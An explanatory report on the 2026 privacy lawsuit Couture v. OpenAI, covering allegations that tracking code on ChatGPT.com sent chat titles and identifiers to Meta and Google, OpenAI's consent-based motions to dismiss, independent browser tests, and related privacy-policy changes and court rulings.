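# Couture v. OpenAI: OpenAI's response and the course of the 2026 ChatGPT tracking lawsuit

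## The lawsuit and what has happened in it since May 2026

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a privacy lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over tracking code on ChatGPT.com. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, filed it on 13 May 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of California. The code consists of scripts from Meta and Google that make a visitor's browser report activity to those two companies. Couture alleges that the scripts sent them the topics of users' prompts, together with data showing who had typed them. OpenAI argues that she has no legal claim, mainly because she agreed to the sharing when she accepted its terms.

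As of early December 2026, the case is still at its opening stage. OpenAI asked the judge, Marilyn Huff, to dismiss it, and asked again after Couture rewrote her complaint. Huff tentatively set a hearing on the second request for 2 November. There is no known ruling, settlement or withdrawal since then, and no known report of the hearing or written opposition from Couture. The last known filing is OpenAI's motion of 19 August. No court has found that the tracking happened as Couture describes, or that it would be unlawful if it did.

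| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Saje Lim sues OpenAI over the same tracking code in the Northern District of California |
| 13 May | Lim drops that suit; Couture sues in the Southern District |
| 16 July | OpenAI moves to dismiss Couture's complaint and asks for a hearing on 5 October |
| Between 16 July and 19 August | Couture files an amended complaint |
| 19 August | OpenAI moves to dismiss the amended complaint |
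| 2 November | Tentative date for the hearing on that motion |

### An earlier suit by the same lawyers

Another California resident, Saje Lim, first brought the dispute to court on Tuesday 5 May, eight days before Couture sued. Lim sued OpenAI in the Northern District of California, the federal district that includes San Francisco, where OpenAI has its head office. Lim alleged that Meta's and Google's code on the ChatGPT site had passed users' queries and identifying information to the two companies without consent. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026), it was one of the first federal suits over the disclosure of what people submit to AI chatbots.

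Lim's complaint is nearly identical to Couture's. Top Class Actions (2026), a news site that covers class actions, names Lim's lawyers as Philip L. Fraietta, Max S. Roberts and Joshua R. Wilner. The same three lawyers, all from one firm, signed Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened Couture's case. Lim relied on the same federal and California privacy laws and sought to represent the same kind of group, a nationwide class with a California subclass. Top Class Actions quotes two sentences from Lim's complaint, one about users' reasonable expectations of privacy and one about how Google Analytics can match website visitors to existing profiles, and both appear almost unchanged in Couture's.

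Lim probably withdrew on 13 May, the day Couture sued. Only p4sc4l, in *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, gives that date, citing the docket, the court's running list of filings. The post is a newsletter item that credits ChatGPT as its writer, so it deserves less trust than the docket would. Top Class Actions published its account of Lim's case on 14 May without mentioning a withdrawal, but a news site can easily be a day behind a court. The date also makes sense because it would be odd for one firm to run two nearly identical suits against the same company in two courts at once.

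The withdrawal was a voluntary dismissal "without prejudice", meaning that Lim kept the right to sue again over the same thing. A plaintiff in federal court can do this by filing a notice, without the judge's permission, as long as the defendant has not yet answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. No judge ruled on whether Lim's claims had merit. Another chatbot tracking case ended the same way that spring. On 1 May 2026, the plaintiff in *Noel v. Perplexity AI* dropped a suit against the AI search company Perplexity, Meta and Google. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) notes that the plaintiff could sue again and that the privacy questions were still unresolved.

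No published account explains why the lawyers changed courts. Couture's complaint justifies suing in the Southern District on the grounds that she lives in San Diego and that a substantial part of the events allegedly took place there. It does not explain why the firm gave up the Northern District or why it continued with a different plaintiff.

Lim's withdrawal does not restrict Couture, because both suits are still proposed class actions. In a class action, one named plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judge must first allow this, a step called class certification, and the plaintiff must show that the group's claims can sensibly go forward together. Until then, the named plaintiff represents no one else, so Lim could give up only Lim's own claim.

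### What Couture alleges

Couture, a private individual, says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026 and entered queries about her health, finances and other private matters. She has had Facebook and Google accounts for several years and says she used them in the same browser as ChatGPT. Her case relies on this detail because the cookies from those accounts would let Meta and Google link her queries to her name.

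The only defendant is OpenAI Global, LLC, a Delaware company based in San Francisco that, according to the complaint, owns and operates the ChatGPT website. Couture alleges that Meta and Google intercepted the messages but does not name them as defendants, whereas the plaintiff in the Perplexity case sued all three companies involved. Because Couture is suing only the company that chose to put the code on its site, several of the claims depend on showing that OpenAI helped someone else intercept messages.

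Bursor & Fisher allege that when a user types a question into ChatGPT, a label for the question appears as the title of the browser tab. Meta's tracking code, the Meta Pixel (the complaint uses its older name, the Facebook Pixel), then allegedly sends that topic to Meta with cookies that contain the user's Facebook ID. Google Analytics allegedly sends the query information to Google too, with cookies tied to the user's Google profile. At login, it allegedly also collects a hashed version of the user's email address, a fixed string of characters that Google can compare with strings it already holds. The lawyers call this wiretapping because it allegedly happens in real time, while the user is talking to the chatbot.

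Of the complaint's 58 numbered paragraphs of factual allegations, 40 describe what Meta's and Google's business tools do on any website, and 12 describe what happens on ChatGPT.com. The worked example is a harmless question about who won the 2005 Super Bowl. Couture identifies her own queries only by subject, without giving their wording, a date, or a record of what her browser sent when she entered them. A plaintiff has good reasons not to publish her medical questions in a court file, and she may not have to at this stage, but the complaint therefore describes what the code can do without documenting what it did with her queries.

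The lawyers also seem to have reused text from older lawsuits over tracking code on medical websites. One passage calls the privacy violation serious because it involved "patients' private communications", though Couture is not suing as a patient. A reference to California's medical confidentiality statute appears in the middle of a sentence about a different law. Some footnotes record a last visit to Meta's help pages in December 2023, more than a year before the use of ChatGPT that Couture describes. These leftovers do not defeat any claim, but they show how standard the legal theory is. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* likewise places the case among numerous privacy suits over embedded analytics tools. This case is unusual because the website is a chatbot, and people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a shop.

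### The four counts

A complaint divides into counts, each a separate legal claim that can survive or fail without the others. Couture's original complaint has four.

The first count rests on the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), the federal wiretap statute, which forbids intentionally intercepting the contents of electronic communications. Couture brings this count for the whole proposed nationwide class. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI intercepted the messages, tried to, or got others to do so.

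The second and third claims rest on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), and she brings them for Californians only. Section 631 prohibits reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, and also prohibits helping someone else do so. Couture needs the helping clause against OpenAI because she accuses Meta and Google of doing the reading. Section 632 forbids using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation unless all parties consent. For this claim, her lawyers must also show that a person typing into ChatGPT could reasonably expect the exchange to stay between the user and ChatGPT.

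The fourth count, also brought for the whole class, combines the related claims of invasion of privacy under the California Constitution and intrusion upon seclusion. Intrusion upon seclusion comes from court decisions rather than a statute, and MediaPost explains that plaintiffs can bring it over highly offensive privacy violations. For this count, plaintiffs don't have to prove an "interception" in the technical sense, but they do have to show conduct bad enough to shock, and judges differ over whether ordinary web tracking meets that standard.

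Couture asks the court to certify the class and order OpenAI to stop. She also wants a jury trial, legal fees and damages, including the fixed sums that the wiretap statutes provide for each violation. She relies on the size of the proposed class to get into federal court, which can hear a class action when the combined claims exceed $5 million and at least one member of the class comes from a different state than a defendant. So if Huff threw out the federal wiretap count, the California claims would not automatically have to move to a state court.

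### The first motion, and a rewritten complaint

OpenAI responded in court on Thursday 16 July with a motion to dismiss. A defendant uses this motion to ask the judge to end all or part of a case because the complaint fails in law. The judge hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence. She assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, though she can ignore bare legal conclusions, and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy.

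MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that Couture had consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting its privacy policy. OpenAI was arguing about what would follow if the disclosures took place, neither admitting nor denying that ChatGPT.com sent her queries to Meta or Google.

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that OpenAI wanted a hearing on 5 October, while Marketing Edge's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of privacy suit as trust battle intensifies* reports that the hearing was already scheduled for that day. The difference hardly matters now, because Couture changed the complaint before Huff could rule on the motion to dismiss.

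An amended complaint replaces the plaintiff's previous one. Federal procedure allows a plaintiff to amend once without permission within 21 days of a motion to dismiss. Many do, because the motion shows where the defendant thinks the complaint is weak, and fixing a weakness is easier than defending it. The motion then usually no longer applies, and the defendant has to file a new one. This happened to OpenAI's July motion. Huff never ruled on it, so the case's continuation doesn't indicate what she thinks of the claims.

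Couture's amended complaint adds material from two OpenAI reports, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). In a January report, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day. In a June report, it put the number of people asking financial questions at 200 million a month. Couture argues from these reports that OpenAI is pushing users to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

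OpenAI's own figures support the point about sensitive use better than the evidence in the original complaint. In May, her lawyers relied mainly on their own assertion that people bring their most personal problems to ChatGPT, along with a February 2023 estimate by the data security company Cyberhaven of how often employees paste confidential company material into it. That estimate has little to do with a woman in San Diego asking about her health. OpenAI's figures are much closer to her situation, and they make it hard for the company to claim that it did not know what people use ChatGPT for.

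The figures help Couture with the parts of her claims that depend on what users expect, such as whether a chat with ChatGPT is a confidential communication and whether passing on its topic would be highly offensive. But they don't show whether the Meta Pixel or Google Analytics collected any of those health and money questions, or what Couture herself typed.

### The second motion and the November date

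OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended complaint on Wednesday 19 August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that the company's central argument was the same as in July, that Couture's acceptance of its terms and privacy policy bars all of her claims. MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), a summary from a regulatory news service, reports that OpenAI cited Facebook's and Google's terms as well as its own, since Couture says she uses all three companies' services. It also reports OpenAI's objection that she is trying to pass off analytics and marketing technology found all over the web as eavesdropping equipment.

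OpenAI also responded to the new material about health and finance. Shopifreaks reports that OpenAI warns users in its policies that their prompts may go to vendors and service providers, with no exception for medical or budgeting questions. Couture treats the sensitivity of these prompts as a reason to expect privacy, while OpenAI treats them as covered by the general warning.

Huff's hearing date of 2 November was tentative. Under the Southern District's local rules, a judge can cancel the hearing on a motion and decide it from the written arguments alone, so the hearing may not have taken place. A judge can also take weeks or months to rule after a hearing, so the lack of a ruling through November would be ordinary for a motion of this kind.

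Huff can rule on each count separately. She could, for instance, dismiss the federal claim and keep one or both of the California wiretap claims. If she finds that the complaint alleges too few facts, she can dismiss it and let Couture file a third version, as judges commonly do in that situation. A final dismissal would let Couture appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. If any count survives, the case moves to discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Couture's lawyers could then demand OpenAI's records of how it had set up the two trackers and what they sent.

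## What OpenAI said in public, and tracking on the ChatGPT site

OpenAI has not yet had to hand over any records of its trackers. The public evidence about them comes from Couture's lawyers and from three research teams, who recorded the traffic leaving a browser with ChatGPT open in spring 2026. Their recordings make it likely that ChatGPT.com was sending chat titles to Meta and Google around the time of the lawsuit. None of the recordings shows a full prompt going from ChatGPT to either company. OpenAI has not publicly answered the allegation outside court. Some time after the tests, it removed the trackers that had been collecting the titles, and it has given no known reason.

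### How the title of a chat could reach Meta and Google

In the Super Bowl example, the site sent out a short title that ChatGPT had made from the user's question, not the question itself. Couture's lawyers give the question as "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" and write as if it became the title of the chat and its browser tab. But their own screenshots of the network traffic, which PPC Land (2026) describes field by field, show the title as "Super Bowl 2005 Winner".

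Meta could get the label because its script runs inside the ChatGPT page. The script reads the tab title and makes the browser send a request to a Facebook address. The browser attaches its Facebook cookies, small pieces of text that let a website recognise a returning browser. If the user is logged in to Facebook, these include the c_user cookie, which contains their unencrypted Facebook ID. Anyone can use that ID to look up their profile and name. Another cookie, fr, holds an encrypted ID, and the browser can send it even after the user has logged out. The captured request, dated 28 April 2026, carried both cookies and the title, so Meta received the topic and the person's identity together.

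Google's code works similarly. It reads the tab title and sends it in a field called "dt", which again contained "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" in the lawyers' capture. A second request from the same day carried a cookie named Secure-3PSID, which according to Bursor & Fisher contains the user's Google profile ID. This request went to an address that belongs to Google Ads, Google's advertising system, though the lawyers attribute both requests to Google Analytics. PPC Land also describes a capture in which the hashed email address, which Google allegedly collects at sign-up or login, appears in a field called "em" alongside the title of the open chat.

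These captures probably don't come from Couture's own browser. Their timestamps are in Eastern time, while she lives in San Diego and two of her three lawyers work in New York State. They seem to come from a test the lawyers ran before suing. They are good evidence of how the site behaved that day, but not of what it sent when Couture used it.

The harmless example also does not show how revealing a title can be. PPC Land quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, who thinks a second call to a language model probably writes the titles. He did not know whether OpenAI instructs that model to leave out health information and other sensitive details. If it does, a question about a cancer diagnosis might produce a title that reveals little. The captures also end when the data leaves the browser, so they could not confirm the lawyers' allegation that Meta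 and Google immediately add what they receive to their advertising datasets.

### How a company matches a hashed email

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Suppose someone signs up for ChatGPT as test@example.com. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns that address into 64 characters beginning 973dfe463ec8. SHA-256 gives the same result for that address on any computer, but changing one letter produces a completely different string.

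Suppose Google has an account holder with the address test@example.com. It can run the same function on that address and store the result with the account. When another website sends a string beginning 973dfe463ec8, Google looks it up among the stored results and finds the account, without having to work backwards from the string to the address.

Couture's lawyers are wrong to write that Google "can decrypt" the hashed addresses because it creates the hash. Decryption means recovering a message with a key, and a hash has no key. Google can recognise an address only if it already holds it or can guess it. Couture says she has a Google account, but she doesn't say she used the same address for ChatGPT.

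The mistake does little to help OpenAI, because matching is enough to identify someone. The complaint cites guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which warns that hashes are not anonymous. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hash can also connect a person's activity on different websites, because every site that uses the same function on the same address produces the same string.

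### What independent tests found

Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". They opened a new account on each, recorded the traffic until the chatbot finished answering, and searched it for the prompt, words from the prompt, chat titles, chat addresses and account details. Seventeen sent some information to an outside company. Three, not including ChatGPT, sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to a Microsoft tool that records what happens on a page. The team also tested ChatGPT's temporary chats, which work a little like a browser's private mode, and saw no content or identifying data reach an outside company.

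A second team, from the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, looked at ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The institute announced the results on 6 May in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), which calls them preliminary. The researchers varied whether they were logged in, which subscription they had and whether they accepted cookies, and they published the details on a website called LeakyLM.

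The largest test came from Stony Brook University in New York. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May, the two weeks around Couture's filing. The researchers worked from the eastern United States and accepted cookies wherever a site asked. On the general-purpose chatbots, they asked about the weather in one chat and for a dentist in another, then moved between the two. They found that 21 services sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. ChatGPT was among those that sent titles, but it did not send prompts.

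| Test | Date (2026) | What left ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bursor & Fisher | 28 April | To Meta: chat title and Facebook ID cookies. To Google: chat title, hashed email and Google profile cookie |
| Jazlan and colleagues | Published in April | To outside companies: a chat identifier, but no prompt or words from it |
| LeakyLM | Published 6 May | To Google: chat title and the chat's web address. To Meta: nothing seen |
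| Bekos and colleagues | 6–20 May | To Meta: chat title. To Google: the account's email address, plain or hashed |

Three of the four tests detected chat titles leaving ChatGPT. The fourth, by Jazlan and colleagues, may have missed them because it stopped recording after the first answer. In a follow-up experiment on nine other chatbots, Bekos and colleagues found that all nine exposed the title when the user returned to an earlier chat, but only six exposed a title or prompt when the user first submitted a question. The pregnancy question that Jazlan and colleagues used is the closest thing to a public test of a sensitive query on ChatGPT, but the early stop makes it weak evidence of whether ChatGPT keeps health terms out of its titles.

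The follow-up also complicates the allegation that the data leaves "in real time". ChatGPT must receive a question before it can title it, so the title must leave after the question, if only by moments. This delay could matter under wiretap laws that cover messages in transit.

The Madrid team never saw Meta's tracker run, although ChatGPT's security settings allowed code from Facebook. The researchers suggest that whether it runs may depend on the type of account, the country or which experimental version of the site a user gets. Location seems a plausible reason, since the two tests that did detect Meta's tracker probably both took place in the eastern United States. The Madrid team did find that Google Analytics received chat titles from logged-in free users, even if they had rejected cookies.

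None of the independent tests checked the most damaging part of Couture's claim, that Meta could connect a topic to a named Facebook user. The Davis and Stony Brook teams both started with clean browsers, which had no Facebook login and so no c_user cookie to send. Only the lawyers' capture shows that connection. The connection is believable because browsers routinely attach cookies in this way, but some browsers block more cookies than others. Jazlan and colleagues chose Chrome because it lacks the tracking protection in Safari and Firefox. Couture's original complaint does not name her browser.

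ChatGPT shows a chat only to its owner unless the owner shares it, so the web addresses that Google received did not give access to unshared chats. On Grok, anyone with a chat's address could often open it, so sending the address to a tracker could expose the whole conversation. Because of ChatGPT's restriction, ndurner argues in *LeakyLM*, a newsletter post that criticises the Madrid study, that ChatGPT was not "leaking your conversations" in the ordinary sense, and that the evidence covers titles, addresses and identifiers. That is a fair reading, though a title alone can embarrass someone.

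These tests were all small. Bekos and colleagues ran one session for each type of account, and their paper's reviewers raised the limited number of sessions as a concern. In those sessions, ChatGPT was one of four services that leaked roughly 12 to 24 times as much from an account with a Gmail address as from one with a non-Gmail address. With so few sessions, the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the tracking affected some users far more than others.

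Couture's allegations also cover 2025, for which there is much less evidence. *ChatGPT's Personal Memory Affects Everything In Responses* (Yesilyurt, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI was using Google Analytics. No known test from that year shows chat titles leaving ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's public response

OpenAI did not respond when MediaPost asked for comment on the lawsuit in May, and PPC Land reported the day after the filing that the company had made no public response. OpenAI has made no known statement about the case since then, apart from its court papers.

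OpenAI came closest to publicly answering the lawsuit's claims 12 days before Couture sued, when WIRED reported on marketing cookies in ChatGPT. A copy of the story is available as askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. In it, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson says the company still does not share people's conversations "or other private user content" with advertisers. She says it works with marketing partners to promote its own products on other websites and apps, but does not share conversations with them.

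Yet within three weeks the Stony Brook team had recorded ChatGPT sending chat titles to Meta. That is hard to reconcile with Christianson's statement unless OpenAI thinks a chat's title is neither part of the conversation nor private content, and the company has not said whether it thinks so. OpenAI may also not have noticed that the titles were being sent. The Meta Pixel routinely reads page titles, which on a shop's website reveal little more than a product name. Bekos and colleagues think chatbots leak titles inadvertently, because companies install these tools as they would on any other site.

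MediaPost reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued in court in August that the company's terms and privacy policy tell users their prompts may go to third parties. That argument and Christianson's assurance in May can both be true, since "third parties" includes suppliers that help run the service as well as advertisers. But a user who had read only the assurance might be surprised by the argument.

### What changed on the site

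Bekos and colleagues report that ChatGPT has removed the trackers that were collecting conversation data, and that they checked this before submitting their paper. They don't say when or why the trackers were removed. They saw the trackers working no earlier than 6 May and their paper came out in October, so the removal happened between those dates. It therefore came after Lim's lawsuit of 5 May, but it could have come before Couture's if the team tested ChatGPT early in its two weeks of testing.

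No known source connects the removal to either lawsuit. The Stony Brook researchers probably didn't prompt it, because they say they notified only the services whose trackers were still in place. The lawsuits and the Madrid study, which came out on 6 May, are obvious possible reasons. The timing was more suggestive at Perplexity, which stopped using the Meta Pixel on 3 April, three days after a user sued over it. The Madrid researchers still say only that that lawsuit was possibly the reason.

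This kind of check also covers only what the browser sends. A company can pass data to advertisers from its own servers, where users and researchers cannot see it, and the Madrid team found signs that Claude and Grok were set up to do this. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send some analytics data through its own web address rather than directly to an outside company. Nobody has shown that OpenAI sends chat titles to Meta or Google through its own servers, but a browser test could not rule it out.

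The better-documented changes to OpenAI's advertising business came before Couture sued. The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and issued a new US privacy policy on 30 April. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had stated explicitly that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners for ads on other sites. The date matters to OpenAI's consent defence because Couture also complains about tracking in 2025, before the new policy was issued.

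ConductAtlas (2026), a service that logs changes to company policies, recorded nine new sentences and 12 altered ones on 1 May, including a new category for marketing partners. The old wording limited every outside company to using the data for its work for OpenAI. According to a separate ConductAtlas assessment, that limit now covers service providers but not marketing partners. In a help article, OpenAI describes the arrangement as "sharing a bit of information with select partners" and gives the example of a free user seeing an ad for the paid version on another site.

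The same update let users opt out under Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy. WIRED found that marketing was on by default for free users. The opt-out was the main new privacy control in ChatGPT that spring, and OpenAI introduced it before Couture sued, alongside an expansion of its marketing.

One policy change recorded after the lawsuit may not be real. On 27 May ConductAtlas logged that general wording about direct marketing had replaced passages about advertisers' data and ad settings. That wording closely resembles what the service had logged as new on 1 May. OpenAI publishes different policies for different regions, so the service may have compared the American version with another one. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists cookies by name, purpose and duration, and counts pixels as cookies. No known source documents a change to that policy or to the site's consent banner in response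 to the case.

### OpenAI's own pixel

OpenAI also has its own tracking pixel, which runs on advertisers' websites and sends OpenAI information about what people do there. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Need Performance Metrics Before OpenAI Goes Public* reported that the company was preparing the pixel for ChatGPT ads in April, before either lawsuit.

A shop installs the pixel to learn whether its ads in ChatGPT lead to sales. When someone clicks an ad, OpenAI adds a code called oppref to the address of the shop's page. The pixel stores that code in a cookie and can send it back to OpenAI when the person buys something, as OpenAI's *Conversion measurement* explains. Captain Compliance's *ChatGPT Cookies*, a guide from a privacy software company, notes that this cookie is set on the advertiser's site, not on ChatGPT.com.

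A later lawsuit, filed in the Northern District of California on 9 September against the jewellery retailer Brilliant Earth, also involves the pixel. Levine (2026), in *Brilliant Earth Tracking Lawsuit Names OpenAI Pixel*, reports that the plaintiff accuses the retailer of letting Meta, Google, TikTok and OpenAI track its customers. The pixel allegedly sent OpenAI the address of each page, the visitor's IP address and browser details, and a lasting identifier. Brilliant Earth is the only defendant, and no court has tested the claims.

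OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel*, a guide for advertisers, says the pixel measures what happens after someone clicks an ad in ChatGPT. The plaintiff, however, alleges that the pixel puts a cookie called __obref on the browser of every visitor, including those who have never clicked such an ad. OpenAI's *Conversions API* confirms that the cookie exists and tells advertisers to follow their own site's consent rules before collecting it.

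OpenAI also uses hashed emails. According to Levine, the plaintiff alleges that the pixel can search a page for email addresses and send OpenAI the hashes, if the shop turns that feature on. OpenAI instructs advertisers to send hashes as 64-character strings and never the raw addresses. Because its own advertising product relies on matching, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue in Couture's case that a hashed email identifies nobody.

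## OpenAI's main defence: that users consented

OpenAI's lawyers argue that even if ChatGPT.com sent Couture's queries to Meta and Google, she had agreed to it. The argument is fairly strong against the complaint that OpenAI used outside analytics at all, because OpenAI disclosed that in its privacy policy. It is much weaker against the allegation that Meta and Google used the topics of her chats for their own advertising, because until 30 April 2026 OpenAI told US users that it did not process their data for targeted advertising.

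### The argument in the two motions

Shopifreaks describes a July motion built on OpenAI's own policy, while MLex reports that the August motion also relied on Facebook's and Google's. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Couture created a ChatGPT account and entered prompts.
2. By doing so, she accepted OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy.
3. OpenAI says in the policy that prompts may go to vendors and service providers, and it makes no exception for any subject.
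4. Couture also uses Facebook and Google, and both companies disclose in their own terms that they collect this sort of data.
5. She therefore consented, so all her claims fail.

Consent could end the whole case because each claim depends in some way on the user not having consented. The two California wiretap sections require everyone's consent, so OpenAI needs the user's agreement, while the federal statute generally requires only one party's consent. Someone who knowingly agreed to a disclosure would also struggle to call it a highly offensive intrusion.

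OpenAI could also argue that Couture consented through her Facebook and Google accounts. If she let Meta collect her activity on other websites, she may have consented to what Meta did even if OpenAI's policy was too vague. MediaPost reports that she described both accounts as "active". That description helps her show that Meta and Google could identify her, but it also ties her to their terms.

In the original complaint, Bursor & Fisher said that OpenAI disclosed Couture's information "without consent". They are not known to have filed a written opposition to the August motion, so it is unclear whether they have used the arguments available to them from OpenAI's policies and earlier rulings.

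### Which policy applied

Couture's complaint covers her use of ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI rewrote the relevant part of its privacy policy two weeks before she sued. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June 2025, contains the older wording. It has a section for residents of US states, so the American edition of that time probably had much the same text.

In that policy, OpenAI counted prompts as personal data and said it might disclose personal data to "vendors and service providers", including providers of "web analytics services". It said those companies would follow its instructions and handle the data "only in the course of performing their duties to us". In the section on US states, OpenAI said it did not share personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising", meaning ads based on what a person does across different companies' websites and apps.

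WIRED saved a copy of the US policy shortly before the change, and askhoma's repost of the story prints the old and new versions side by side. The old version had the same statement about advertising and almost the same clause, though OpenAI had added "marketing service providers" to the list of suppliers. In the new version, OpenAI added that it would give "limited information" to marketing partners "who are not service providers". OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, five days after Couture sued, kept those changes.

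| Version | Outside companies that could receive data | Statement on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Vendors and service providers, including web analytics | No sharing for cross-contextual behavioural advertising |
| Just before 30 April 2026 | The same, with marketing service providers added | The same |
| From 30 April 2026 | Vendors, service providers and marketing partners | Limited sharing to promote OpenAI's products, depending on the user's choices |

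The lawyers recorded a chat title going to Meta on 28 April, two days before the new policy. OpenAI cannot use a later policy to show that users had already consented, so for that recording, and for everything Couture did in 2025, it has to rely on the older text, including the statement about advertising.

OpenAI has a stronger argument that it told users about the change itself, because it emailed them on 30 April. But in that email, as WIRED quotes it, OpenAI also told users that their conversations "are private and are not shared with marketing partners". If OpenAI uses the email to prove that Couture knew about the new policy, it will also show that it reassured her about the issue she is suing over.

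Under the new policy, sharing with marketing partners also depends on each person's settings. The marketing setting was on by default for free users, but WIRED found it off in two paid accounts. What Couture agreed to after 30 April could therefore depend on whether she paid for ChatGPT or changed the setting, and neither is publicly known.

### Whether Couture accepted the policy

Most people accept online terms without reading them, and courts often enforce those terms anyway. The Ninth Circuit, whose published decisions bind Huff, enforces them if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the person unambiguously showed agreement, for example by clicking a button. A company that can prove the person actually knew the terms does not need to show that the notice was conspicuous.

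The court applied this test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Katherine Chabolla had signed up for a trial of ClassPass, a subscription service for fitness classes, through three screens that each mentioned its terms. Two of the three judges decided, based on small details of wording and layout, that she had not agreed to them. They thought the notice on one screen was too easy to miss. On another, the notice began "By signing up you agree", but the button said "Continue", and they thought it unclear that pressing it meant signing up.

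No published account of Couture's case shows the screen she saw. The closest description comes from a later suit over children's use of ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers say a child only has to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". The lawyers were trying to show how little a child has to do, so they may have left out a notice beside the button. If ChatGPT told Couture that clicking "Continue" meant accepting the terms, OpenAI is in a better position than ClassPass was, but vaguer wording would leave it with the same problem.

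Accepting the terms is also not quite the same as accepting the privacy policy. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI (2024) sets out how it may itself use what people type, and describes the privacy policy as important reading that is not part of the terms. This doesn't defeat the defence, because a person can consent to a disclosure without making a contract about it. But OpenAI's argument then depends less on the terms Couture accepted than on what the company told her and whether she would have understood it.

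People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024. In 2025, the site showed them a line by the prompt box saying that by sending a message they agreed to the terms and had read the privacy policy. This may be why OpenAI's July motion relied on entering prompts as well as on creating an account. OpenAI needs that line to show consent for anything Couture typed while logged out, if she ever used the site that way. Only her own consent matters for now, but many other people would be in the same position, because PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes a proposed class of everyone in the US who entered queries on the site.

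### Two rulings from 2026

In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to enforce the terms of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, against a user who had filed a proposed privacy class action. xAI wanted to move the case to Texas under a clause in those terms that said where users could sue. The judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

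This is the closest known ruling to Couture's situation. It concerned a chatbot, and the judge examined both the sign-up screen and the chat screen, the two places where OpenAI says Couture accepted its policy. But the ruling covers only Grok's screens. Another judge could reach the opposite result under the same test if ChatGPT's notice is more prominent.

The xAI case also differed slightly in that xAI needed a contract, because only a contract could oblige the user to sue in Texas. OpenAI needs to show consent to a disclosure, which a court can sometimes infer from clear notice and continued use. That might save OpenAI's defence if its sign-up screen fell just short of forming a contract, but it would not help much if Couture never had a fair chance to notice the policy.

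A September ruling in a case against Meta favoured OpenAI's argument. Another federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's messaging platforms secretly captured Facebook users' "voiceprints", recordings of the features that make a voice recognisable. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found the plaintiff had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he signed up.

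Both the result and the reasoning help OpenAI, because the judge was willing to end a privacy case on the basis of consent given at sign-up. But that plaintiff was suing a company over its own use of his data, after accepting its terms, whereas Couture objects to OpenAI passing her data to two other companies. A judge could accept that she let OpenAI use her prompts and still find that she had not let it send their topics to Meta.

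The two results are compatible because the Grok judge decided whether the user had adequate notice of any terms, while the voiceprint judge decided what a user had agreed to. OpenAI has to win on both points if it relies on its own policy. Neither decision binds Huff, because district judges do not have to follow one another.

### Whether "service providers" includes Meta and Google

In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit explained how to read a privacy policy. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser without turning on "sync", a feature that copies browsing data to a Google account. Google said in its general privacy policy that it collected data about people's browsing, but it said in a separate Chrome notice that personal information stored in the browser would not go to Google unless the user turned sync on. The trial judge decided that the general policy was enough to show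 consent and ruled for Google without a trial.

The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user reading Google's disclosures would think they were agreeing to this particular collection. The judges said that such a user does not have a business lawyer's skill with legal language. They also said that agreeing to one practice is not consent to a substantially different one. Google had to prove consent because it was the party relying on it.

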